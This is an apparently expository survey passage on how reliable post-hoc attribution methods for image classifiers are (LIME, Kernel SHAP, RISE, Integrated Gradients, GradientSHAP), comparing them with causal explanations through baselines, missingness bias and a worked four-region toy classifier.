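# The reliability of local post-hoc explanations of image classifiers, and how they compare with causal explanations

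## Local explanations of image classifications and what would make one reliable

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "goldfinch" or "killer whale". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples by adjusting millions of coefficients. Nobody writes down the rule a network learns, so it can do well on its test images without its developers knowing what in the pictures it responds to. A local post-hoc explanation is meant to show which parts of a single image led to the classifier's output for that image. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for producing such explanations, but two methods applied to the same picture often disagree, so it is unclear what any one of them reliably shows.

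### From pixels to a heat map

A classifier receives a colour image with H rows and W columns as a list of 3 × H × W numbers, three for each pixel. The classifier is a function that turns this list into K numbers, one per class, and its answer is the class with the largest number. The number for the class under discussion is the class score. It may be a logit, which is the network's raw output and can take any value, or a probability, which the network obtains by rescaling the logits to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The choice matters because a patch of the picture can raise the probability of "wolf" merely by lowering the logit of "husky", since the probabilities must add up to 1.

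An explanation is local if it concerns one image. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) contrasts this with global explanation, which describes a model's behaviour across a whole dataset. A local explanation of one wolf picture may therefore not apply to another. An explanation is post hoc, as *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses the term, if it works on a finished model that nobody designed to be explainable. The alternative is to build a model whose workings a person can follow from the start. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about language models, warns that built-in interpretability is also only a claim until someone tests it. Its example is attention, the mechanism by which a network weights some parts of its input over others. Many researchers took the weights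 as a ready-made explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on that reading.

Most post-hoc methods for images are attribution methods, which give each pixel or region a score for its part in the classifier's output. A heat map usually displays these scores as a coloured layer over the picture, with hotter colours for higher scores. Some information is lost in making the map. The web article *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) follows a common recipe that adds up the scores of the three colour channels, drops the sign and caps the top one per cent so that a few extreme pixels do not make the rest hard to see. The resulting map does not show whether a pixel raised or lowered the class score.

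### Why hiding part of an image needs a baseline

One way to test whether a region of an image mattered is to remove it and measure how the class score changes. Covert and colleagues found that 26 existing methods are based on this idea. However, most networks can't process an image with a missing region, whereas a sentence with a word deleted is still a sentence.

Let *f*(*x*) be the class score for a whole image *x*, and let *S* be the set of pixels to keep. An explanation needs a new function *F*(*x*, *S*) that depends only on the kept pixels and equals *f*(*x*) when *S* contains all of them. Infinitely many functions satisfy this, because the requirement ties *F* to *f* only where nothing is missing, so someone has to choose one. The simplest choice is to fill the remaining pixels with fixed values *r*, called the baseline, and run the classifier on the result, so that *F*(*x*, *S*) =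 *f*(*x* on *S*, *r* elsewhere). Common baselines are black, grey, the mean colour and a blurred copy of the image; some methods use a second network to generate content for the gap. The methods discussed in later sections, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, RISE, Integrated Gradients and learned masks, all involve such a choice.

No baseline is neutral. Covert and colleagues point out that blurring leaves large smooth objects such as mountains mostly unchanged, so the "removed" pixels still affect the score. Generated content looks more natural but makes the explanation depend on another model, which may have faults. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns no importance to black pixels, even if they make up most of a killer whale, because replacing black with black changes nothing. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a similar problem with medical data.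 If a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, zero is a poor stand-in for "not measured" because the model will treat it as a dangerously low reading.

A more serious problem is that a partly masked picture is usually off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's output on it may reveal little about how it classifies the original. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of a photograph of a flatworm. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, classified the result as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on the pattern. It made these errors whether the patches were the most important ones, the least important ones or a random selection. When half of each image in a large set was blacked out at random, its predictions were concentrated in a few classes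 such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", because it was classifying the grid of black squares, which looks rather like a crossword, instead of the original image.

The same thing happens where the stakes are higher. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias in Feature Attribution Explanations*|

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* describes a network fine-tuned to detect tumours in brain scans. The network correctly returned "tumour" for a complete scan, but returned "healthy" when irrelevant parts were blacked out and the tumour was still visible. An attribution method that compared the two outputs would attribute the tumour diagnosis to the irrelevant parts.

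Vision transformers partly avoid this problem because they process an image as a set of patches, so one can leave patches out without putting anything in their place. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer mostly kept its original prediction or moved to a related class. At worst, it classified the flatworm as a sea slug. But this helps only with vision transformers, and only if the user actually removes the patches. The tumour detector was also a vision transformer, and it failed because its patches were blacked out instead of removed. Other options are to retrain the network on masked images or, as Sridhar and colleagues propose, to adjust its outputs with a small correction learned from masked examples. Both can help, but the explanation then describes a slightly different classifier from the one that made the decision.

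An alternative to removal is the plain gradient, which measures how the class score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. But a confident classifier's score is often almost flat around the image, even with respect to pixels it depends on heavily. Integrated Gradients was designed largely to avoid this problem, which it does by reintroducing a baseline.

### Four things "reliable" can mean

People who call an explanation reliable may mean that it is faithful, stable, robust to changes in settings or useful for some task. A method can have any one of these properties and lack the others.

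Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the classifier computes. Jacovi and Goldberg separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes a simple, deliberately bad classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, hand-picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the model predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose. For a correctly classified wolf in snow, a heat map highlighting the muzzle and ears would be plausible but unfaithful, and a user who trusted it would keep a broken classifier. A heat map highlighting the snow would be faithful, even though it would look like a mistake.

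Asking people whether a heat map looks right therefore does not measure its faithfulness, and neither does checking how well it overlaps with a hand-drawn outline of the object. Training can even widen the gap between how plausible a map looks and how faithful it is. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted items of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and planted misleading cues: a coloured square in the corner, a background that went with the label, or a colour cast over the whole image. They then trained networks with a penalty for attributions that strayed from the clothing. The share of attribution on the clothing rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images where the cue no longer matched the label rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on the clothing with everything else masked, which changes the data instead of the heat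 map, raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Attribution share and accuracy are on different scales, so one gain should not be divided by the other, but an improvement in the maps was clearly poor evidence of an improvement in what the networks relied on.

Perfect faithfulness is probably an unrealistic requirement. A heat map is far simpler than the network it describes, so it must lose information, and for some images the loss will matter. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a single counterexample proves little against a method, and that it is more productive to ask how faithful the method is for particular models and inputs.

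Stability is the degree to which repeated runs on the same image and classifier give the same explanation. It is an issue because several methods work from random samples of masked images. Stability is easy to have on its own: a "method" that always highlighted the centre of the picture would be perfectly stable and would tell us nothing about any classifier. (Some writers also use the word for a different property, that small changes to the image should not change the explanation much.)

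Robustness to settings concerns choices that the user makes, such as the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics of these methods, gives a small example. A model multiplies two inputs, *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁*x*₂, and both inputs are 1, so the output is 1. With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of ½, as expected from the symmetry. With the baseline (1, 0), the scores for the same model and output become 0 and 1, because only the second input differs from its baseline value.

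Sarpong and Commey do not think this is a defect, provided that the user reports the baseline and does not present the scores as the only correct ones. The two results answer different questions, one about a change in both inputs and the other about a change in the second alone. This seems mathematically right, but it is less reassuring in practice. Someone looking at a heat map of a brain scan may have no reason to prefer a black baseline to a grey one, and would like to know whether the same region would be highlighted with either.

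How useful an explanation is depends on the task, such as finding a fault in the classifier or deciding when to overrule it. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, reviews explanation methods for images, text and graphs and argues that none has proved reliable for every purpose a user might have. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier with an explanation system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs that came with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every explanation they saw was false.

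### Interventions and causal models

Causal explanations address the same problem with a more explicit definition of "led to". A structural causal model is a set of variables in which each variable with causes inside the model has an equation that gives its value in terms of those causes. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes. In the model, this means replacing the variable's equation with the chosen value and working out how the variables that depend on it change. Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. In the husky and wolf photographs, snow was a sign of a wolf, but painting the snow green would not have changed which animal was there.

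It would, however, have changed the classifier's output. The causes of that output are easy to confuse with the causes of the correct label. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) calls a background spurious when it is correlated with the correct label in the training data but not causally related to it. The snow is spurious in this sense, but it is still a cause of the trained classifier's output, so an explanation of the classifier should include it.

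Sarpong and Commey warn against reading attribution scores as causal effects, such as the amount the prediction would change if a feature increased by one unit. The warning is sound, but attribution and causal explanation are less distinct than it implies. Covering a region and running the classifier again is an intervention on the classifier's input. Most removal-based attribution methods condense many such interventions into one number per region, which need not equal the effect of any single intervention.

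Causal explanations of image classifiers come in two main kinds, which differ in what they intervene on. One kind intervenes on pixels. In the model of Chockler and colleagues, each pixel has a variable that is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if a masking value replaces it. An output variable is 1 if the class stays the same as for the full image, and the classifier supplies the equation for this variable. The model has no arrows between pixels. Covering one pixel does not alter the others, even though neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so Chockler and colleagues argue that leaving out these arrows is accurate for images and not just convenient. They then use the theory of actual causality, which defines when one particular event caused another, to look for small sets of pixels that are enough to keep the classification. A masking value is still a baseline, so this approach has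 the same difficulty with flatworms and crosswords.

The other kind intervenes on concepts, such as "snow" or "striped fur", or on latent factors, the few numbers a generative model builds an image from, each ideally controlling one visible aspect. These explanations are closer to how people describe pictures. For example, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) explains the behaviour of several well-known networks by sets of concepts, and finds that many of the sets mix relevant concepts with spurious ones. A language model rated the concepts' relevance, so the ratings measure plausibility, and a set containing a spurious concept may accurately describe a network that uses the background. Changing a concept is more complicated than covering a pixel, because it requires a way to translate "less snow" into new pixel values. It is also harder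 to defend the assumption that the variables do not influence one another.

### A toy classifier

Real networks are too complicated for anyone to work out by hand what a method should return, so a very small classifier will be useful for comparing definitions. Divide an image into four regions, A, B, C and D. The output is 1 if C is visible or if A and B are both visible, and 0 otherwise. One may picture C as an animal's face, A and B as its body and tail, and D as a patch of sky. With *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* equal to 1 for a visible region and 0 for a hidden one, the rule is

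*f*(*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) = *c* + *ab* − *abc*.

The last term prevents the formula from giving 2 when A, B and C are all visible. Of the 16 ways to show or hide the regions, ten give an output of 1: the eight in which C is visible, and the two in which C is hidden but A and B are both visible. D never affects the output. A and B matter only as a pair, and C alone has the same effect as that pair. The rule defines the output when a region is hidden, so the toy classifier needs no baseline, and any disagreement between two explanations of it must have another cause.

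## Scoring regions by hiding them: LIME, Kernel SHAP and RISE

The simplest removal-based method, called occlusion, hides one region at a time. Zeiler and Fergus used it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to test whether a network was locating the object in a photograph or relying on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the classifier's output at each position. Occlusion takes fairly little computation. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) ran it in *RISE* with a 64 × 64 pixel square moved eight pixels at a time, which comes to 441 positions on a 224 × 224 image.

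For the toy classifier, occlusion gives every region a score of 0. If A or B is hidden, C still produces an output of 1, and if C is hidden, A and B produce it together. The zeros are correct, since no single region is necessary for the output. But the output would fall to 0 if all the regions were hidden, and the scores don't show which regions produce it. The same thing can happen whenever a picture contains more evidence than the classifier needs, which is probably common, since most photographs of an animal show both its face and its body.

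The reverse, showing one region at a time with everything else hidden, takes just as little computation. The outputs are then 0, 0, 1 and 0, which identifies C but misses A and B because they work only as a pair. LIME, Kernel SHAP and RISE are all meant to avoid this problem by hiding many regions at once, in many combinations.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a surrogate model to the classifier's answers on altered versions of one image. "Model-agnostic" means that it needs only the classifier's outputs and no access to its internals. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out the image version as the software runs it by default:

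1. An algorithm called quickshift divides the image into *m* superpixels, each a patch of similar colour. On the photographs that Garreau and Mardaoui tested, *m* was about 60 on average.
2. The program draws *n* = 1,000 random vectors *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ, each with one entry per superpixel. Every entry is 1 (visible) or 0 (hidden) with probability ½.
3. For each vector, it makes a new image by filling every hidden superpixel with that superpixel's own mean colour.
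4. The classifier processes the new images and returns class scores *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ.
5. Each new image receives a weight that depends on how much of the original is still visible.
6. A weighted linear regression predicts the class scores from the vectors. The coefficient of a superpixel is its attribution score.
7. The program highlights the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

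If *k*ᵢ superpixels are visible in image *i*, its distance from the original is δᵢ = 1 − √(*k*ᵢ/*m*), and its weight is

πᵢ = exp(−δᵢ² / 2ν²),

where ν is the kernel width, 0.25 by default. The regression then chooses the intercept β₀ and the coefficients β₁, …, βₘ that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (*y*ᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼ*z*ᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ².

The first sum penalises errors in predicting the class score. The second penalises large coefficients, which makes this a ridge regression. The second sum has little effect when λ is 1, the default, and there are many more samples than superpixels.

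The weights are meant to make the surrogate local by giving more influence to images that resemble the original. An image with a tenth of its superpixels hidden has a weight of 0.98, one with half hidden 0.50, and one with three quarters hidden 0.14. But the coin flips in step 2 hardly ever produce an image close to the original. With 60 superpixels, the chance that a quarter or fewer are hidden is below one in 10,000. Almost all of the 1,000 images therefore have roughly half the picture missing, and the surrogate mainly describes how the classifier responds to such images. This makes the surrogate local only in a loose sense, and it makes the problem of off-distribution images hard to avoid.

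The replacement colour also affects the scores. Filling a patch of clean snow with its own mean colour leaves it white, so its score can be near zero even if the classifier depends on it. *Why Should I Trust You?* describes hiding superpixels by turning them grey, so the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow might look much better under the current default, which uses the mean colour, than it did in the original demonstration. In the documentation of the official LIME software, the entry for the argument that sets this colour contains only "TODO".

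The paper and the software differ in other ways too. *Why Should I Trust You?* measures distance between the images themselves, while the software measures it between the on/off vectors. The paper also selects a small number of superpixels before fitting their coefficients, but the software fits all of them by default. Two people who report using LIME may therefore have run noticeably different procedures.

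Some classifier behaviour can't be explained by any list of superpixels. The LIME paper gives the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", where the cue is spread over the whole picture. The paper also warns that if the classifier is strongly non-linear even near the image, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. It suggests estimating how well the surrogate fits and showing the user the result. The software returns such an estimate, R², the share of the variation in the class scores that the surrogate accounts for, but the usual picture of five highlighted superpixels omits it.

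The toy classifier is an example of a poor fit. Its scores are easiest to work out when the kernel is so wide that all images have the same weight. A region's coefficient is then the mean output over all on/off patterns where the region is visible, minus the mean over those where it is hidden. When C is visible, the output is always 1. When C is hidden, the output is 1 only if A and B are both visible, which happens in a quarter of the patterns, so C scores ¾. When A is visible, the output is 1 unless B and C are both hidden, so the mean is ¾. When A is hidden, the output is 1 only if C is visible, so the mean is ½. A therefore scores ¼, and so does B. D scores 0 because the mean is ⅝ whether or not D is visible.

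Wide kernels are also used in practice. The LIME wrapper in DIANNA's *Source code for lime_image* has a default kernel width of 25, at which even a completely hidden image keeps more than 99.9 per cent of the full weight. At the official width of 0.25, and without the ridge penalty, the same regression on all 16 patterns gives A and B about 0.24 each, C 0.56 and D −0.01.

With the wide kernel, the surrogate's intercept is 0, so it predicts ¼ + ¼ + ¾ = 1¼ for the complete image, which is the image being explained. The true output is 1. When only A and B are visible, it predicts ½, but the true output is again 1. The surrogate's R² is 0.73, and it still ranks the regions sensibly.

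### The Shapley value and Kernel SHAP

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. Here the players are the regions and the payoff is the class score. If we start with every region hidden and reveal them one at a time, the Shapley value of region *i* is the change in the class score when *i* appears, averaged over all possible orders.

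Let *N* be the set of all *m* regions and *F*(*S*) the class score when only the regions in *S* are visible, with the baseline everywhere else. Then

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*m* − |*S*| − 1)! / *m*!] × [*F*(*S* with *i* added) − *F*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of regions in *S*. The fraction is the probability that exactly the regions in *S* come before *i* in a random order. Occlusion uses a single term of this sum, the one in which *i* comes last.

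For the toy classifier, D can be ignored because it never changes the output. That leaves six orders of A, B and C, and in each of them the output switches from 0 to 1 exactly once:

- in the order A, B, C it switches when B appears;
- in the order B, A, C it switches when A appears;
- in the other four orders it switches when C appears.

The Shapley values are therefore ⅙ for A, ⅙ for B, ⅔ for C and 0 for D.

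They add up to 1, the difference between the output for the complete image and the output with everything hidden. This always holds. It is also always true that a region with no effect on any pattern scores 0, that interchangeable regions score the same, and that the scores for a sum of two classifiers are the sums of their separate scores. Shapley proved that no other way of dividing the payoff has all four properties. Wide-kernel LIME, whose scores on this classifier add up to 1¼, lacks the first. (Game theorists know its scores as Banzhaf values, which give equal weight to every set of players instead of every order.)

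The formula does not look much like a regression. However, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that LIME's regression returns exactly the Shapley values if one drops the penalty on large coefficients and gives an image with *k* visible regions the weight

*w*(*k*) = (*m* − 1) / [(*m* choose *k*) × *k* × (*m* − *k*)],

where (*m* choose *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* regions out of *m*. This is Kernel SHAP. The weight is infinite when *k* is 0 or *m*, which in practice means that the surrogate must match the classifier exactly on the fully hidden image and on the complete one. With four regions, a pattern with one or three visible has a weight of ¼ and a pattern with two visible has a weight of ⅛. Fitting the toy classifier's 16 outputs with these weights gives ⅙, ⅙, ⅔ and 0.

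LIME's weights fall steadily as more of the picture disappears, while Kernel SHAP's are symmetric, so an image with one region visible counts as much as an image with one region hidden. With 60 regions, the images with exactly one region hidden together carry about 15 times the combined Kernel SHAP weight of those with exactly half hidden. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights were a guess, whereas theirs follow from stated properties. This is a fair point, but those properties settle only how to combine the outputs on altered images and do not make the outputs themselves any more meaningful.

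Lundberg and Lee define *F* differently from most people who work with images. Their *F*(*S*) is the classifier's expected output given the visible part of the image, which means averaging over plausible contents for the hidden part. They simplify this to a single fixed baseline by assuming that the features are independent and the classifier is linear. However, the features of a photograph are not independent, and a neural network is not linear. Scores computed with a fixed baseline are still Shapley values, but of a game in which absent features are replaced with grey or whatever other baseline is used.

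### How many samples Kernel SHAP needs

Calculating the Shapley values exactly requires running the classifier on every on/off pattern. Four regions have 16 patterns and 60 regions have about 10¹⁸, which would take a classifier that processes a thousand images a second more than 30 million years. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. In practice, Kernel SHAP runs the regression on a sample of patterns, so it only estimates the Shapley values.

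The smallest sample that determines all the scores has *m* + 1 patterns, including the empty and the complete one. For the toy classifier, that leaves three patterns to choose. If they show A alone, B alone and D alone, all three outputs are 0, and the regression gives A, B and D a score of 0 and C a score of 1. If they instead show A with B, A with D, and B with D, the outputs are 1, 0 and 0, and the scores are ½ for A, B and C and −½ for D. D then appears to count heavily against the class, although it never affects the output. Both sets of scores add up to 1, as Shapley values should, so checking the total would not reveal the problem.

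If the effects of the regions added up, five patterns would have been enough. *Shapley Values* (2025), a mathematical study of these sampling schemes, shows that Kernel SHAP is exact for an additive *F* once the sampled patterns are varied enough to determine the scores. The errors come from interactions, like the one between A and B. In *SurrogateSHAP*'s (2026) synthetic tests, the relative error was about 10⁻¹⁴ when *F* was linear but levelled off near 10 per cent when interactions dominated.

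*SurrogateSHAP* attributes this plateau to Kernel SHAP's linear assumption. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same linear regression is exact for any *F* when it runs on every pattern. Most of the plateau is probably due to sampling error falling slowly. In *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020), Covert and Lee found on three tabular datasets that the variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of samples. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many samples, and the error curve would look almost flat on a chart next to that of a method that improves faster.

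Sampling patterns in pairs, so that each one goes into the regression with its exact opposite, improves the estimates with little extra computation. *PolySHAP* (2026), which extends the regression with terms for interactions, proves that paired Kernel SHAP gives the same estimates as a regression that explicitly includes every interaction between two regions. Its image experiments used at most 20,000 samples and between 9 and 16 regions, few enough to calculate the true values and measure the error. A user with 60 superpixels can't do this and has to judge the error from how much the scores change between runs.

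### RISE

RISE, or Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, needs neither superpixels nor a regression. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel as the average class score over random masks in which that pixel is visible. If *M*ᵢ(*u*) is the value of mask *i* at pixel *u*, between 0 for hidden and 1 for visible, the estimate from *n* masks is

*R*(*u*) = [1 / (*n* × E[*M*(*u*)])] × Σᵢ *f*(*x* under *M*ᵢ) × *M*ᵢ(*u*),

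where E[*M*(*u*)] is the average visibility of the pixel. In other words, RISE adds up the masks, with each mask counting in proportion to the class score it produced.

Petsiuk and colleagues build each mask from a 7 × 7 grid, setting each cell to 1 or 0 with probability ½. They mask cells rather than independent pixels because scattered changes to single pixels can affect a network's output far more than the amount hidden would suggest, and because the number of possible masks would be astronomical. They enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, interpolating so that the edges are soft, and crop it to the image's size at a random offset. A pixel near the edge of a cell is therefore partly dimmed, and the random offset varies where the cell boundaries fall. They used 8,000 masks for ResNet-50 and 4,000 for VGG16, another convolutional network.

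The masks' offsets and soft edges give every pixel its own score, so the heat map has none of LIME's hard borders. This smoothness comes from the masks rather than the network, and it makes the map look more precise than it is. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell is 32 pixels wide, so a much smaller detail can't appear as a sharp spot, however strongly the classifier depends on it.

The maps can still be informative. When ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep, RISE traced the "cow" score to the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that black sheep may have been scarce in the training data. They also show failures in which background noise remains because the number of masks is limited. Part of this noise comes from the formula, which divides by a pixel's expected visibility instead of how often it was actually visible. A pixel that happened to be visible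 slightly more often than average therefore gets a slightly higher score, even if it is irrelevant.

Averaging nevertheless copes better than regression with a very small sample. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, combined the scoring rules of several methods with the same masks, dividing each image into about 49 segments. Their measure compares the class score when the least important pixels disappear first with the class score when the most important disappear first, and higher is better. With 50 random masks, RISE's averaging reached 16.0 and the LIME and SHAP regressions only 6.8. This is not surprising, since a regression with 49 scores and an intercept has 50 unknowns to determine from 50 outputs. With 400 masks the three rules were close together, between 22.3 and 24.1. (The SHAP regression they describe is not quite the standard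 one, because it multiplies the data by the kernel weight where weighted least squares requires its square root.)

With unsmoothed on/off masks of its four regions, the toy classifier has a mean output of ¾ when A is visible, ¾ when B is visible, 1 when C is visible and ⅝ when D is visible.

### Four questions about the same classifier

No sampling error, baseline or segmentation affects the numbers below. They differ only because they are answers to different questions.

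| Method | A | B | C | D | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | How far does the output fall if only this region disappears? |
| LIME, very wide kernel | ¼ | ¼ | ¾ | 0 | How much higher is the mean output with this region visible than with it hidden, counting all patterns equally? |
| Kernel SHAP, all patterns | ⅙ | ⅙ | ⅔ | 0 | How much does the output rise, on average, when this region appears in a random order? |
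| RISE, plain masks | ¾ | ¾ | 1 | ⅝ | What is the mean output when this region is visible? |

RISE gives D a score of ⅝, which is the mean output over all 16 patterns, so for this classifier a score of ⅝ means "no effect". Subtracting ⅝ from each RISE score and doubling the result gives the wide-kernel LIME scores exactly. If both sets of scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the two heat maps are identical, with A and B at ⅓. When LIME and RISE disagree about a real photograph, the cause is therefore more likely to be the segmentation, the smoothing, the kernel or sampling noise than a difference in how they define importance.

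More samples would not remove the difference between LIME and Kernel SHAP. C scores three times as much as A under wide-kernel LIME and four times as much under Kernel SHAP because the two methods average the same 16 outputs in different ways. Neither ratio is the true one, so a user would need a reason to prefer averaging across random patterns, as LIME does, or across random orders, as Kernel SHAP does.

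LIME, Kernel SHAP and RISE agree on the ranking, with C first, A and B equal, and D last. But none of their scores shows that A and B matter only as a pair, or that C is enough without them. A second classifier with output *a*/6 + *b*/6 + 2*c*/3 also has Shapley values of ⅙, ⅙, ⅔ and 0, so Kernel SHAP would produce the same heat map for both classifiers. Yet hiding C lowers the second classifier's output from 1 to ⅓ and leaves the first's unchanged.

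## Integrated Gradients, gradient-based SHAP variants and learned masks

LIME, Kernel SHAP and RISE use only the classifier's outputs, and need hundreds or thousands of them to explain one image. Someone with access to the network itself can also use backpropagation to compute the plain gradient for all pixels in a single backward pass. This takes very little computation and gives every pixel its own score, but the gradient at the image itself is often the wrong thing to measure.

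### Why a gradient can vanish

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a network that has one input:

*f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*),

where ReLU(*z*) is *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, although changing the input to 0 would remove the entire output. This is saturation: the evidence is already more than sufficient, so a little more or less of it makes no difference.

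The toy classifier is saturated too. To give it a gradient, we can let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* take any value between 0 (hidden) and 1 (fully visible), keeping the rule *f* = *c* + *ab* − *abc*. The derivatives are *b* − *bc* for A, *a* − *ac* for B, 1 − *ab* for C and 0 for D. When the whole image is visible, all four are 0. The plain gradient thus gives the same uninformative result as occlusion, for the same reason.

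### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced, adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the image. Let *x*′ be the baseline, and let the picture fade in along the straight line *x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′) as α goes from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the class score changes along this line at the rate

Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) × ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ.

Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in the class score, *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′). The sum has one term for each pixel value, and the integral of that term is its attribution:

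IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα.

The attributions must add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness. For the one-input network with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is ½, and multiplying it by the difference between the input and the baseline, which is 2, gives an attribution of 1.

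When the baseline for the toy classifier has everything hidden, all four values equal *t* a fraction *t* of the way along the path. A's attribution is the integral of *t* − *t*² from 0 to 1, which is ½ − ⅓ = ⅙, and B's is the same. C's is the integral of 1 − *t*² over the same range, which is ⅔, and D's is 0. These attributions equal the Shapley values that Kernel SHAP returns when it uses every pattern.

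Whether Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP match depends on how the classifier responds to half-faded regions. Guillermo Owen proved in 1972 that the two calculations agree if the output is a polynomial in which no variable is squared or raised to a higher power. Suppose the rule were *c*² + *ab* − *abc*² instead. It gives the same output for all 16 ways of showing or hiding the regions, so Kernel SHAP would still return ⅙, ⅙, ⅔ and 0, but Integrated Gradients would return ¼, ¼, ½ and 0. The difference is starker if the output is the smaller of two inputs, which rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3. Integrated Gradients then assigns all of the output to the input that reaches 1, because it is the smaller one throughout the path, while the Shapley values are ½ each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

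Programs approximate the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total of the attributions within 5 per cent of its correct value, and they advise users to check the total and add points if it is off. This check is useful for detecting numerical error, but it can't show whether the baseline is a good choice, because completeness holds for every baseline.

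The usual baseline for photographs is black. The factor *x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′ is then zero for black pixels, so they get no credit however large the gradients are along the path, and it is small for dark grey pixels, which reduces their credit. Sundararajan and colleagues chose black because it contains no objects and gives a class score near zero. They note that an image of random noise also contains no objects, but that black may produce cleaner pictures of edges, which is a reason to find the explanations more plausible rather than more faithful.

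An application to eye disease shows why the baseline matters to a user. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" concluded that a network grading diabetic damage from photographs of the retina focuses on the boundary of a lesion, because the attributions were positive around the edges of lesions and negative inside them. But these scores compare the lesion with a black image. A doctor would probably want to compare it with healthy retina, and that baseline might give a different pattern.

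Another weakness is that much of the path contributes little except noise. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) tracked the class score along the path for 100 photographs. On average, the score was flat at first, then changed rapidly, then levelled off. They argue that gradients in the flat parts are mostly irregular spikes. Their variant divides each step's change in the class score among the pixels, using weights that stay nearly equal unless some squared gradients are large. When the image was altered very slightly, its maps changed about 47 times less on average than those of the next-best method. However, the weights are never zero, so pixels that the classifier ignores also get a share. With the setting they recommend, which they chose for networks with many more inputs, the toy classifier's scores would be about 0.24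 each for A and B, 0.29 for C and 0.23 for D.

### GradientSHAP

An obvious remedy for the blind spot at black is to use many baselines. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, average Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from the training data and call the result expected gradients. Calculating a full integral for every baseline would be slow, so they draw a baseline *x*′ and a point α at random each time and average the single products

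(*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) × ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ.

With other photographs as baselines, a black pixel can get a nonzero score, because few of those photographs are black in the same place. The pixel scores add up to the class score for this image minus the mean class score over the baselines.

Software usually calls this calculation GradientSHAP, and sometimes adds random noise to the image. According to the documentation of Captum, a library of attribution methods, the result approximates Shapley values if the input features are independent and the explanation is linear, meaning that the effects of features add up. The independence assumption fails for photographs, as it did for Kernel SHAP. The linearity assumption is stronger than necessary, because the path calculation gives the toy classifier's Shapley values even though that classifier is not linear. But the approximation can fail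 even with four regions and one baseline, as the version with *c*² shows.

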